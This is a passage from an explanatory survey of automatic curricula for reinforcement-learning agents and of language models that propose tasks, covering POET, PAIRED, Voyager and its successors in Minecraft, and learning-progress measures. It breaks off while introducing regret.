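# Language models as curriculum designers in open-ended learning systems

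## What an automatic curriculum is and why language models were asked to design one

An automatic curriculum is a procedure that decides what a learning program should practise next, without a person picking each exercise. Most of these programs learn by trial and error in games and physics simulations. The order of practice matters a great deal because a program may never learn a task if it starts there, but may learn it after the right preparation. Since 2023, several research groups have used a large language model to choose the exercises. The model suggests a task in words, and in some systems it also writes the code for the practice environment, the scoring rule and the test of success.

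### Learning from reward

Nearly all of this work uses reinforcement learning. A *learner*, usually a neural network, acts in an *environment*, a simulated world with its own rules and starting state. At each time step the learner receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a numerical *reward*. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*. Training adjusts the learner's *policy*, its rule for turning observations into actions, to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count slightly less, so the quantity to maximise is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The *success rate*, p, is the share of attempts at a task that succeed.

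In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained a two-legged walker to cross two-dimensional obstacle courses. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode runs until the walker finishes the course or 2,000 time steps have passed. The walker has solved a course when it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

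That reward is frequent, since the walker earns it for every bit of forward movement. Many tasks give reward only on completion. A learner that begins by acting at random must then complete the whole sequence by luck before it has anything to learn from, and the number of possible sequences grows combinatorially, as Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. Learners can also fail when reward is frequent. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three hard courses, one with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps, with five runs per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still loses few points and falling loses 100.

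A *curriculum* is the order and mix of tasks on which a learner trains. The block-building game Minecraft and Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation that researchers often use instead, both show why a curriculum helps. To mine iron in Crafter, a player needs a stone pickaxe, which requires stone. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, and making one requires wood and a crafting table, which is itself made from wood. Suppose, for illustration, that a beginner completes each of five such steps by chance once in 50 attempts. The beginner would then complete all five in a single episode about once in 312 million episodes. A learner that practises collecting wood first gets a reward about every 50 attempts, becomes reliable at it, and then searches for the next step with wood already in hand. It now regularly gets close to iron, even though iron is as hard to mine as before.

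A person can write a curriculum for Crafter by hand, ordering the tasks from easy to hard. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is close to impossible for a very large set of tasks, because the designer would have to know how hard each task is relative to the others and which ones suit the learner at each stage of training.

### Curricula before language models

POET develops the courses and the walkers together. A run starts with flat ground and one untrained network, and the program then repeats three operations:

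- It copies courses whose walker already scores at least 200 and randomly changes their settings: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, the roughness of the ground.
- It trains every walker a little further on its own course.
- At intervals it tries each walker on the other courses, and a visitor that outscores the resident replaces it.

A new course enters the pool only if its walker initially scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. Among the remaining candidates, the program prefers courses unlike those it has already had.

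Exchanging walkers between courses mattered a lot. In one run, a walker on flat ground settled into shuffling in a crouch. A copy moved to a course with small stumps kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. The program later moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the original walker after the same amount of training. Without exchanges, POET solved no courses in the hardest of three difficulty classes.

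Wang and colleagues also tried an ordinary curriculum with the same amount of computation as POET. It started on flat ground and made the obstacles harder step by step towards a chosen hard course. It often solved the easiest class of target courses but fell well short on the two harder classes. The comparison favours POET, because the targets were courses that POET had already solved. POET also cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Still, the result is decent evidence that steadily raising the difficulty towards a target is sometimes the wrong approach.

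*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named and formalized the general problem. In *unsupervised environment design*, developers leave some settings of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm fills them in to suit the learner's current ability. Each filled-in version is a *level*. Two simple ways of choosing levels work poorly. Random placement scatters blocks and almost never produces a corridor. A level generator that is rewarded whenever the learner fails ends up walling off the goal, so the learner gets an impossible maze and learns nothing from it.

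Their own method, PAIRED, trains a second learner on the same levels and rewards the generator for the gap between the two:

regret = return of the second learner − return of the main learner

PAIRED rewards the generator for the gap between the two learners' returns, where a return is a learner's total reward for an episode. In practice, it compares the second learner's best attempt with the main learner's average, which reduces noise. The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, where both learners get nothing, or for a maze that both solve equally well. It is rewarded for levels that the second learner can solve and the main learner can't yet. If learners get extra reward for quick solutions, the easiest of those levels give the generator the most reward. As the main learner catches up, the generator has to find harder ones.

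Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on hand-drawn mazes that none had seen in training. PAIRED's learner did best, but it reached the goal in only 40% of trials on Labyrinth and 18% on Maze. Training against the purely hostile generator gave 10% and 0%, and training on random levels gave 0% on both. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) added several fixes to PAIRED, including a bonus for varied behaviour, so that it matched methods that replay levels from earlier in training.

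POET and PAIRED can only generate environments within a space that a person has defined. POET's settings have maximum values, so once the walkers can cope with the widest permitted gap and the highest permitted stump, the run can't progress much further. A larger space postpones this point. AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, trained in a space of 25 billion task variants, with a curriculum that favoured the ones it could learn most from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that novelty still began to level off after about a month of training, and attributes this to the limits of the task space and of the agent's network.

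A larger space of possible tasks also makes another problem worse. POET and PAIRED choose levels mainly by difficulty, but a task of the right difficulty can still be pointless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that keeps rearranging the silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is learnable and technically new, so a curriculum that selects tasks only for room to improve could keep choosing them indefinitely. Adding a formula for novelty or diversity has often worked poorly, because learners tend to find behaviour that scores well on the formula but is otherwise trivial.

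### What counts as open-ended

The goal of POET is *open-ended learning*, which keeps producing new and learnable tasks without a fixed end goal. Hughes and colleagues give a testable definition of open-endedness. An observer watches a system's products arrive one after another (courses, say, or successive versions of an agent) and tries to predict later ones from those seen so far. The observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

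- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at time t, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes product T easier to predict.

A television showing static fails on novelty because the observer soon learns that the picture is uniform random noise, and after that no frame is more surprising than the last. A television that keeps switching between unrelated, arbitrary channels continues to surprise the observer, but it fails on learnability because past channels don't help predict the next one.

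The definition accounts for what is interesting only through the observer's error measure, which covers whichever features the observer chooses to predict. This moves the silverware problem into the choice of error measure but doesn't solve it, because someone still has to supply one that ignores forks.

However long POET runs, its settings cannot produce a door, a tyre swing, a swimming world or a game of chess. To remove this limit, Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed a generator able to create any possible learning environment. Clune called it "Darwin Complete", by analogy with "Turing complete", which describes a system that can carry out any computation. The search space would be so large that finding anything useful in it may be intractable, and Clune did not settle on what the generator should be rewarded for. One suggestion was to favour worlds that experienced learners pick up faster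 than beginners do, and in which they still have something to learn. That would exclude arbitrary puzzles and worlds that are too easy, but it is less clear whether it would exclude trivial variations, such as another arrangement of forks.

### Bringing in a language model

A language model looked like a way both to choose tasks worth learning and to move beyond a fixed set of environments. Its training text contains a great deal of writing about which things are hard, useful or dull, and Zhang and colleagues reason that the model should have absorbed some of the writers' judgement. Language models can also write code, and Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) note in *OMNI-EPIC* that Python can in principle express any computable environment, so a model that writes Python is not confined to a list of obstacle heights. Still, the model's suggestions may not suit a particular learner. Tests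 of two early systems, both from 2023, gave mixed results on this point.

Du and colleagues' system, ELLM, used Codex, a 2021 OpenAI model, to suggest goals in a modified version of Crafter. At every step, Codex based its suggestions on a list of verbs and a text description of the learner's situation. A smaller language model compared the suggestions with a caption of what the learner had just done, and the learner earned a reward if the match was close enough. With that reward alone, the learner unlocked about six of Crafter's achievements per episode. Methods that rewarded only novelty unlocked fewer than three, and a learner rewarded using the game's own list of valid goals unlocked nine. About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable, but it never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the learner needs to get stone and make any progress beyond that. ELLM filtered out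 goals already achieved in the same episode but otherwise gave Codex no record of what the learner had mastered or missed, so the system had no way to reveal the omission.

LMA3 does pass such a record along. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) put a learner in a text-only kitchen and used gpt-3.5-turbo to propose goals built from things the learner had already done, describe what it achieved afterwards, and judge whether it had succeeded. In 10,000 episodes the system collected around 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, against 69 in a hand-written baseline. This count overstates the variety of goals, since two wordings of the same act can count as two goals. Compared with human labels on 100 episodes, the model judged 9% of the failures to be successes and 9% of the successes to be failures. Its more ambitious goals were nearly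 all recipes, which Colas and colleagues attribute to the kitchen offering little else to do. The learner was also crude. It stored one action sequence per goal and replayed it in a kitchen that started out the same way every time. LMA3 therefore provides much weaker evidence about learning goals than about inventing them.

If Hughes and colleagues are right, a better model alone would not make such a system open-ended, because a model trained on a fixed dataset eventually stops being novel to an observer who can model that dataset. Lasting novelty has to come from continued outside feedback on whether the model's ideas worked. In a curriculum, the learner's record of success and failure provides that feedback.

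### The loop

Later systems automate different parts of the same cycle. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, proposes tasks inside an existing world, OMNI selects the tasks worth learning, and OMNI-EPIC also writes the worlds. In the steps below, the *task proposer* is the language model that suggests what the learner should try next.

1. Record. Look up what the learner has tried so far in the *archive*, which holds earlier tasks with their code and outcomes.
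2. Propose. Show the task proposer part of the archive and ask for the next task in plain words.
3. Filter. Drop the proposal if it is far too easy, far too hard, or a trivial variation on an earlier task.
4. Build. Turn the description into a runnable environment with a starting state, rules and a *reward function*, the code that scores behaviour during training.
5. Train. Let the learner practise.
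6. Check. Apply a separate *success check* to decide whether the learner did the task.
7. Store. Add the task and its outcome to the archive, failures included, and go back to step 1.

The order can vary. OMNI-EPIC, for instance, filters for interest after it has written the code. Feeding the outcome back to the task proposer matters more, and makes this a *closed loop*. In an *open loop*, the proposer gets no information about how the practice went.

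Faldor and colleagues use the task "cross a bridge with moving segments" to explain their environment code. The same task, with a made-up archive, can also illustrate one pass through the cycle. Suppose the archive shows that a small simulated robot can cross a solid bridge but has failed to jump a wide gap. From those two entries, the proposer suggests the bridge with moving segments, which reuses the crossing skill and requires timing as well. This proposal passes the filter, whereas a solid bridge a few centimetres longer would not.

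A language model then writes the code. One function places the robot at the near end and sets the position of each segment, another moves the segments at every time step, a third rewards progress across the bridge, and a fourth ends the episode when the robot falls off. If the code does not compile, the model receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to five times in OMNI-EPIC.

The robot practises, and the success check tests whether it has reached the far side. This check has to be separate from the reward, because a robot that rolls halfway across and stops still earns a fair amount of reward for progress. If the robot does this, the task enters the archive as a failure. The proposer's next prompt can then include both the success on the solid bridge and the failure on the moving one, which makes a bridge with a single moving segment an obvious thing to try.

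## Proposing the next task from the agent's current state

In *VOYAGER*, Guanzhi Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 control of a Minecraft character and told it to discover as many different things as it could. Their agent, Voyager, is the simplest form of the loop. The game already exists, so nobody has to build a world or write a reward function. The learner is a language model that writes programs, and its weights never change. Voyager stores what it learns during a run as text: the tasks it has completed, the tasks it has failed, and a library of programs that worked.

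### What the task proposer sees

Before each new task, GPT-4 receives a prompt with these contents:

- the overall goal of discovering diverse things, and a set of rules for the next task
- the character's inventory, equipment, position, health and hunger
- its surroundings: the type of terrain, the time of day, the kinds of block and creature within 32 blocks, other blocks it has seen recently, and any chests it knows about
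- the tasks it has completed
- the tasks it has failed, under a heading that calls them too hard
- some questions about Minecraft, with answers

A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes the questions and then answers them. It must write five to ten, each about something specific, such as how to get diamond ore or what to do after making a wooden pickaxe. It can also look up the matching page of a Minecraft wiki, though Wang and colleagues treat this as optional because GPT-3.5 could already answer questions about the game well.

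The rules strongly influence which task GPT-4 proposes. The next task must be one short phrase, such as mining three logs. It should be new and interesting, but not too hard for the character's current tools and skills. GPT-4 may repeat an old task only if the character needs more materials for a harder one. It may not suggest making a shelter, even at night, because a character that stays in one place discovers nothing. It must also avoid placing, building, planting and trading, because the version of GPT-4 available at the time could read only text, and a list of inventory items doesn't show whether a wall is standing.

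Voyager relies on GPT-4 to judge which tasks are too hard. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning before it names a task, but Voyager has no numerical estimate of the chance of success. Later systems compute one from the learner's record.

The prompt also grows during a run. At first it contains only the nearby blocks, the character's position and equipment, and a short inventory of basics like logs, planks, coal and simple tools. It adds nearby creatures after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, and the terrain type after ten. After fifteen, it adds health, hunger, the time of day, and the questions and answers. The schedule is meant to have the agent start with basic skills before GPT-4 gets more information to respond to. Wang and colleagues used this schedule in every experiment, so its effect is unknown.

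### From a proposal to a stored program

*VOYAGER* gives the example task of making a stone shovel. In a second call, GPT-4 receives the task, the character's state, some general advice from GPT-3.5, and the five stored programs that look most relevant, and writes a JavaScript function. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, turns the commands in that function into walking, digging and crafting. Wang and colleagues built helper functions on top of Mineflayer, such as mineBlock, which finds the nearest blocks of a given type, walks the character over, digs them out and picks them up.

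The first program for the shovel fails. The game's chat log shows that the character needs two more sticks for the shovel, and two more planks for the sticks. GPT-4 receives this message with its old program and any interpreter error, and rewrites the function so that the character counts its sticks first, makes more from planks if it has too few, and chops down a tree if it has no planks either. After each round, a third call to GPT-4 checks the inventory against the task and either confirms success or says what is missing. GPT-4 gets up to four rounds per task. After a fourth failure, the task goes on the failed list and the proposer picks another.

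A program that passes the check goes into the skill library. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it, and another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. To find programs for a later task, Voyager embeds GPT-3.5's advice about that task, along with the latest messages from the game, and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. In a test of 309 lookups, the right program came first 80% of the time and was among the five 96.5% of the time.

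Because the language model is instructed to write reusable functions, later programs can call earlier ones. For instance, the stored program for smelting five pieces of iron calls an earlier program for making a furnace if the character doesn't have one. Voyager gets better at Minecraft by building on its stored programs in this way, without any training.

### Results in the first world and in a new one

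Wang and colleagues ran three trials of 160 prompting iterations, each a round of writing and running a program. A task takes one to four rounds, so a trial allows at least 40 tasks. Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, averaging about 63. The best of three comparison agents, AutoGPT, collected 11, 22 and 25, which makes Voyager's average 3.3 times as high. The other two, ReAct and Reflexion, never collected more than five. These counts treat oak logs and acacia logs as different items, so they somewhat overstate the variety.

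Voyager made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three trials. It made its first wooden tool after an average of 6 iterations, its first stone tool after 11 and its first iron tool after 21. It made a diamond tool in only one trial, after 102 iterations. The item list for that trial contains a diamond sword but no diamond pickaxe.

To test the skill library, Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it hadn't done before. The table shows the average number of iterations, with successes out of three attempts in brackets. The limit was 50 iterations.

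| | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |
| Voyager without the library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| AutoGPT | (0/3) | (0/3) | (0/3) | (0/3) |

The library cut the average time by between a fifth and a half. But Voyager also succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it, so GPT-4 could do most of these tasks without the library's help. The test doesn't evaluate the open-ended curriculum, because people chose the tasks and GPT-4 only broke them into steps.

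### How much the curriculum contributed

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4's curriculum in Voyager by replacing it. When a program picked tasks at random from a list of 101 items, Voyager found 93% fewer items, or four or five in total. A hand-written curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's. In a separate test without the skill library, Voyager kept up with the full system at first and then levelled off.

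Neither replacement is a strong baseline. Voyager had obtained the 101 items itself, often after many preparatory steps, so a random draw could require iron leggings from a character with no items. The hand-written curriculum listed ten steps, beginning with three logs and ending with one diamond. A character could complete it with only about a dozen kinds of item, so it was bound to score poorly on a count of different items.

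Wang and colleagues did not test two comparisons that would have been more informative. One is a simple program that reads the game's recipes and always picks an item whose ingredients the character can obtain. The other is GPT-4 proposing tasks without any information about the character. The results show that task order matters a great deal in Minecraft and that GPT-4 can find a workable order, but they don't show how much it helps to react to the character's situation.

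The comparison with other agents has a similar weakness. ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT were developed for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft. ReAct and Reflexion received the whole instruction, to explore and get as many items as possible, with nothing to break it into tasks. AutoGPT did divide it into subgoals, but counted a subgoal as complete whenever the program ran without an error, even if the character had obtained nothing. That is a serious handicap, given that Voyager itself found 73% fewer items without its success check. So a good part of Voyager's lead probably has little to do with choosing tasks well. The test in a new world supports this, because GPT-4 split up the tasks for both Voyager and AutoGPT, and Voyager still succeeded 11 times without its library while AutoGPT never succeeded.

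Voyager's results also depended on programming skill. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs and GPT-4 still proposed the tasks, Voyager found less than a fifth as many items as when GPT-4 did both.

In the code interface, Mineflayer also handled all the movement, and the helper functions handled much of the searching. The instructions for writing code limit searches to 32 blocks and include the line "Do not cheat", but a search within that distance can still find blocks through solid rock, so the agent can call mineBlock for an ore it has never seen and walk directly to it.

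In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to hidden blocks helps by running six language models, most of them recent, in identical Minecraft worlds under two conditions. The tools could find any block the game had loaded around the character in one condition, and only blocks the character had seen or touched in the other. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76–94% of runs with access to hidden blocks and in 32–40% without it. In a test with one model, limiting that access to Voyager's 32-block range preserved nearly all of the advantage.

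Voyager's task proposer may have benefited as well. According to Yi and colleagues' classification, Voyager's prompts aren't limited to what the character could see. The list of nearby blocks could therefore include buried ore, and GPT-4 could propose mining it because it was listed.

GPT-4 had also learned about Minecraft from its training text before the first trial. *Lomekwi* (2026) uses the example of rotten flesh. To get some, an agent has to come across a zombie, realise that it will drop the flesh, and then kill it. GPT-4 had already learned the second step. Voyager is therefore weak evidence about a world that nobody has written about, where the proposer would have to work out which actions lead to which results. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that filters out tasks a model can solve from prior knowledge of Minecraft and hides the prerequisites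 of the rest. It was difficult even for advanced models that take both text and images.

### Tasks that cannot be done

GPT-4 sometimes proposed making items that didn't exist in Minecraft at the time. Wang and colleagues mention a copper sword and a copper chestplate. These are natural guesses, since the game had copper ingots and had swords and chestplates of other metals.

When GPT-4 names a nonexistent item in its program, the mistake is easy to repair. In one example, GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe" out of acacia planks. The interpreter returned an error because no item had that name, and in the next round GPT-4 made an ordinary wooden axe. If the task itself is impossible, rewriting the program can't help. GPT-4 uses up its four rounds, a fortieth of a whole trial, and the task goes on the failed list.

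The proposer receives the list of failed tasks the next time it chooses a task, but with little information about why they failed. In Voyager's published pseudocode, its input includes the character's state and the names of completed and failed tasks, but not the error messages or the comments from the success check. A copper sword and a diamond sword can therefore both be listed as failed, although only the diamond sword is worth retrying, once the character has found diamonds. Wang and colleagues describe the freedom to retry failed tasks as an advantage, which it is for tasks that were proposed too early. The list can also contain tasks that the character completed, because the success check sometimes missed a success.

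Passing on the reason for each failure would be an easy improvement. Checking each proposal against the game's list of items before GPT-4 writes any code would be even easier, but this only works in worlds that have such a list and for tasks that name an item.

### Adding screenshots for building tasks

Voyager avoided building because GPT-4 couldn't see the result. Wang and colleagues showed that it could build a house and a Nether portal, the gateway to another region of the game, when a person looked at the screen and commented on each attempt or divided the work into smaller steps.

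In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) used screenshots instead of a person. They switched to GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images, and gave a picture of the character's view to the task proposer, the program writer and the success check. They also changed the task proposer's goal to building as many diverse things as possible, each a small step beyond the last. They removed the ban on building tasks and instructed the proposer to keep at least 16 blocks of dirt in the inventory as scaffolding.

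Over 12 runs of 50 iterations, VoyagerVision completed an average of 2.75 different structures, and 39% of its building tasks succeeded. Smyth and Suglia then switched off the task proposer and gave the agent ten attempts at each of five specific structures. The agent built the pole seven times, the stairs six times, the wall and the pyramid twice each, and the Nether portal once. It often failed on natural terrain because it couldn't find a flat place to stand and build.

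Smyth and Suglia describe the original Voyager as incapable of building, but its instructions also forbade building. Because Smyth and Suglia didn't test a version with the new instructions and no screenshots, their experiment can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of allowing the agent to build. The images probably mattered for checking the finished structures, given how much human comments had helped the earlier system.

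Screenshots made no clear difference to gathering materials. Using text alone, Voyager with GPT-4o needed an average of 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, and it reached iron within the 30-iteration limit in two of three trials. With screenshots, it needed 9 and 19 iterations, and again reached iron in two of three trials. Both versions were slower than the original Voyager, even though Smyth and Suglia had added a rule telling GPT-4o to make a crafting table early. They suspect that the old instructions suited GPT-4 better. Three trials per version, compared with figures from an earlier paper, are weak evidence of a real decline, but a newer model evidently doesn't automatically make Voyager better.

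### Later tests with 2026 models

In a harsher test in November 2026, *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Voyager on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without the hand-written helpers such as mineBlock. Thirty agents each played for 30 days of game time, starting from the same point in the same world, and only one made a diamond tool. In the control condition, the same model planned its own days without a separate task proposer, a skill library or memory from one day to the next, and 16 of 30 agents made diamond tools.

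Yuan and colleagues caution that these figures describe their adaptation, not the original Voyager. The first task is fixed in Voyager's code and can fail repeatedly without the helpers, so they let the proposer take over after five failures in a row. They also left out the questions and answers drawn from the wiki. The fixed first task can't be the main problem, because in the nine runs where no agent got past iron, 25 of the 27 agents made iron tools, on average within the first four days. These agents then went more than three weeks without making a diamond tool.

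Over the 30 days, the Voyager agents died an average of 229 times each, compared with 28 in the control. About 88% of their deaths had the same cause as an earlier one and happened in nearly the same place. Voyager's task prompt has no entry for deaths, so nothing in it would discourage the proposer from sending the character back to where it died. The control kept a full transcript of each day until the following dawn, which may be why it repeated deaths less often.

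Yuan and colleagues also rebuilt Echo, a 2026 system that proposes each new task by analogy with earlier successes. Their version used Voyager's code for writing and checking programs, and 26 of its 30 agents made diamond tools. This suggests that Voyager's way of choosing tasks was part of the problem, although Echo also stores its experience differently. Echo's agents got stuck replacing one material with another of the same grade until Yuan and colleagues added a rule that each new task must go beyond the success it was modelled on.

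Strong models now do well without a separate task proposer. Yi and colleagues also asked their six models to collect as many kinds of item as possible in two hours of game time. The models had neither Voyager's curriculum nor a growing skill library. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, averaged 172 kinds with access to hidden blocks and 137 without. Voyager's total of 63 isn't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues limited the number of iterations instead of the game time, and Yi and colleagues gave their models a ready-made set of abilities. But the gap is large enough that results from 2023 are a poor guide to how much a proposer helps today.

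Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four general-purpose coding agents a single instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Without a prescribed plan, the agents divided up the work, kept shared notes of places and lessons, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 2,783 programs. A current model can evidently order its own intermediate tasks when a person supplies the goal. The run didn't test whether the agents could keep finding worthwhile goals after killing the dragon, which open-ended learning also requires.

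### Choosing what goes in the prompt

Wang and colleagues replaced Voyager's curriculum as a whole and never took its prompt apart, so the case for each ingredient is indirect.

The inventory and the list of completed tasks seem to be the most valuable parts of the character's state. They let the proposer account for which tools the character has and what it can already do, which a random curriculum ignores. Both are short and easy to extract from a game. A description of the surroundings helps the proposer suggest tasks that use what is nearby, such as collecting sand and cactus before iron if the character starts in a desert. To test exploration, a designer should remove anything the character hasn't seen from that description.

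Recording failed tasks keeps the proposer from immediately suggesting them again. The record would be more useful if it briefly gave the cause of each failure, such as a missing ingredient or an item that doesn't exist. The deaths in Yuan and colleagues' experiment are a good reason to record dangers too.

Generating questions and answers requires extra model calls and probably adds little in a game as well documented as Minecraft. It makes more sense in an unfamiliar world, provided the system has a manual or wiki to consult. Screenshots are worth including when text can't show whether a task has succeeded, as with building a wall or a staircase. VoyagerVision gives no reason to use them otherwise.

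The proposer's instructions take almost no effort to write, but they can change the whole curriculum. Echo's agents stopped swapping materials only after Yuan and colleagues required each new task to involve some progress. The rule against building limited Voyager to tasks it could check from text, but it also excluded much of what people do in Minecraft. A designer who improves the success check should therefore recheck which of the proposer's restrictions are still necessary.

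## Estimating which tasks the agent can learn next

Voyager relied on GPT-4 to estimate whether a task was too hard. An agent trained by reinforcement learning provides better evidence, because it attempts the same tasks many times and a program can count its successes. Several methods use those counts to choose tasks, and they can rank the same tasks quite differently.

The simplest method is to train on tasks where the agent has a moderate success rate. POET similarly accepted only courses on which a walker's first score was neither too low nor too high.

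*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) explains how selecting tasks with middling success rates can go wrong in Minecraft. A character can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of episodes, a learner that has mastered the task still succeeds only 20% of the time, and the curriculum would keep assigning the task even though the learner can't improve. The right success-rate cut-offs may also vary between tasks and shift during training.

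They therefore used *learning progress*, the recent change in the learner's success rate on a task. Once the success rate for jungle planks settles at 20%, learning progress is zero and the curriculum switches to other tasks.

### Calculating learning progress

The obvious way to measure progress is to compare the success rate now with the success rate some time ago. If the interval Δt is too short, the difference is mostly noise. If it is too long, the estimate misses recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues show that the expected squared error is approximately

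2σ²/(nΔt²) + ¼(μ″)²Δt²

Here σ² is the variance of a single attempt's outcome, n is the number of attempts at each of the two times, and μ″ is the curvature of the true success rate over time. The error is smallest when the interval between the two times is Δt = (8σ²/(n(μ″)²))^¼, so more attempts allow a shorter interval. The researchers compared two moving averages, which use all the earlier measurements, instead of two snapshots.

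In OMNI, Zhang and colleagues adopted this method and added a correction for luck. At regular intervals, the program tests the learner on every task and makes five calculations for each one:

1. Correct the measured success rate, t_eval, using the success rate of random actions, t_rdn: t_norm = (t_eval − t_rdn) / (1 − t_rdn).
2. Update the recent average: p_recent ← 0.1 × t_norm + 0.9 × p_recent.
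3. Update the gradual average, which is an average of the recent one: p_gradual ← 0.1 × p_recent + 0.9 × p_gradual.
4. Reweight both averages with f(p) = (1 − θ)p / (p + θ(1 − 2p)), where θ = 0.1.
5. Take the absolute difference: learning progress = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|.

Suppose the corrected success rate on a task jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there. The recent average rises first and the gradual average follows. Without the reweighting, the gap between them grows to 0.17 by the ninth test, then shrinks to 0.03 by the fortieth. The task therefore gets extra practice for a while after the learner starts to succeed, then loses its priority.

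The function f stretches differences between low success rates and compresses differences between high ones. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts for 0.19, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 counts for only 0.02. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted the learner to acquire many skills, so they cared more about raising the success rate on a new task from almost nothing to 5% than about perfecting an old one. Reweighting also makes up for the delay in the averages. In the example above, the reweighted gap peaks at the third test instead of the ninth.

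But f undervalues tasks that a beginner often completes by accident. If random actions succeed 40% of the time and the learner improves to 55%, f rises by only 0.06. After correcting for luck, the same improvement runs from 0 to 0.25, and f rises by 0.75. Zhang and colleagues tested the correction in Crafter, with ten runs of 30 million time steps per version. With the correction, the learner had a higher average success rate and learned more tasks.

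The program then converts learning progress into a training mix. It standardises the values across tasks, passes them through an S-shaped function and scales the results to add up to 1. The S-shaped function levels off at high values, which keeps one or two fast-improving tasks from taking up nearly all the training. Kanitscheider and colleagues aimed to spend about 90% of training on the fifth of tasks with the most progress.

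### Why losses count as progress

The last calculation takes an absolute value, so a task gains priority whether its success rate rises or falls. Neural networks often lose old skills when trained on something else, and with the absolute value, the learner goes back to practise them.

Kanitscheider and colleagues tested learning progress as a way to choose tasks in Minecraft. Their network saw the game as images and had five minutes to obtain an item that the training program chose from a list of 107. They counted an item as learned if the success rate exceeded 5%. When the program chose items at random, the network learned 17. Adding a small bonus for obtaining any item on the list, even one that hadn't been assigned, raised this to 43. Limiting the bonus to items that the network couldn't yet obtain reliably raised it to about 70. With the same limited bonus, choosing items by learning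 progress instead of at random raised it to 82.

Another version counted only improvements. With it, the network reached 79 items but repeatedly forgot a large share of them. For example, when the network got better at collecting saplings, the curriculum assigned saplings more often. The network then spent more time on the surface and improved at other surface items, so the curriculum assigned those as well. Meanwhile, the network forgot how to mine. Because declines didn't count, the curriculum returned to underground items only when the network began to improve at them again by chance, 1,000 to 2,000 training updates later.

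Kanitscheider and colleagues plotted only one run per version because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they report that results varied little between runs. The difference between 82 and 79 is small, and the repeated collapses are better evidence for counting losses. They did not test learning progress without the bonus. That test would have been informative because the network makes no learning progress on an item it has never obtained, so something else has to produce the first success.

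### The learnability score and regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use a simpler measure, the *learnability score*:

learnability = p(1 − p)

The score is zero for a task that the learner always or never solves and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a success rate of one half. Rutherford and colleagues give three reasons for using it:

- The learner gets a success to learn from with probability p, and it can still improve by at most 1 − p, so the product is a rough measure of expected improvement.
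- Earlier researchers proved that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the task with the highest score gives the largest expected improvement at each step.
- p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the learner is.

A similar reason to aim for a 50% success rate applies to training language models on problems with checkable answers. Under GRPO, a common training method, the model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from how each attempt's score compares with the group's average. *Learning on the Job* (2025) notes that these differences are largest, on average, when half the attempts succeed.

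Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling For Learnability, typically generates 5,000 random levels, lets the learner attempt them without training on them, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 training updates, the learner trains on levels drawn half from this set and half from new random ones. The method then repeats the search.

The main alternative in unsupervised environment design is *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the learner's actual return:

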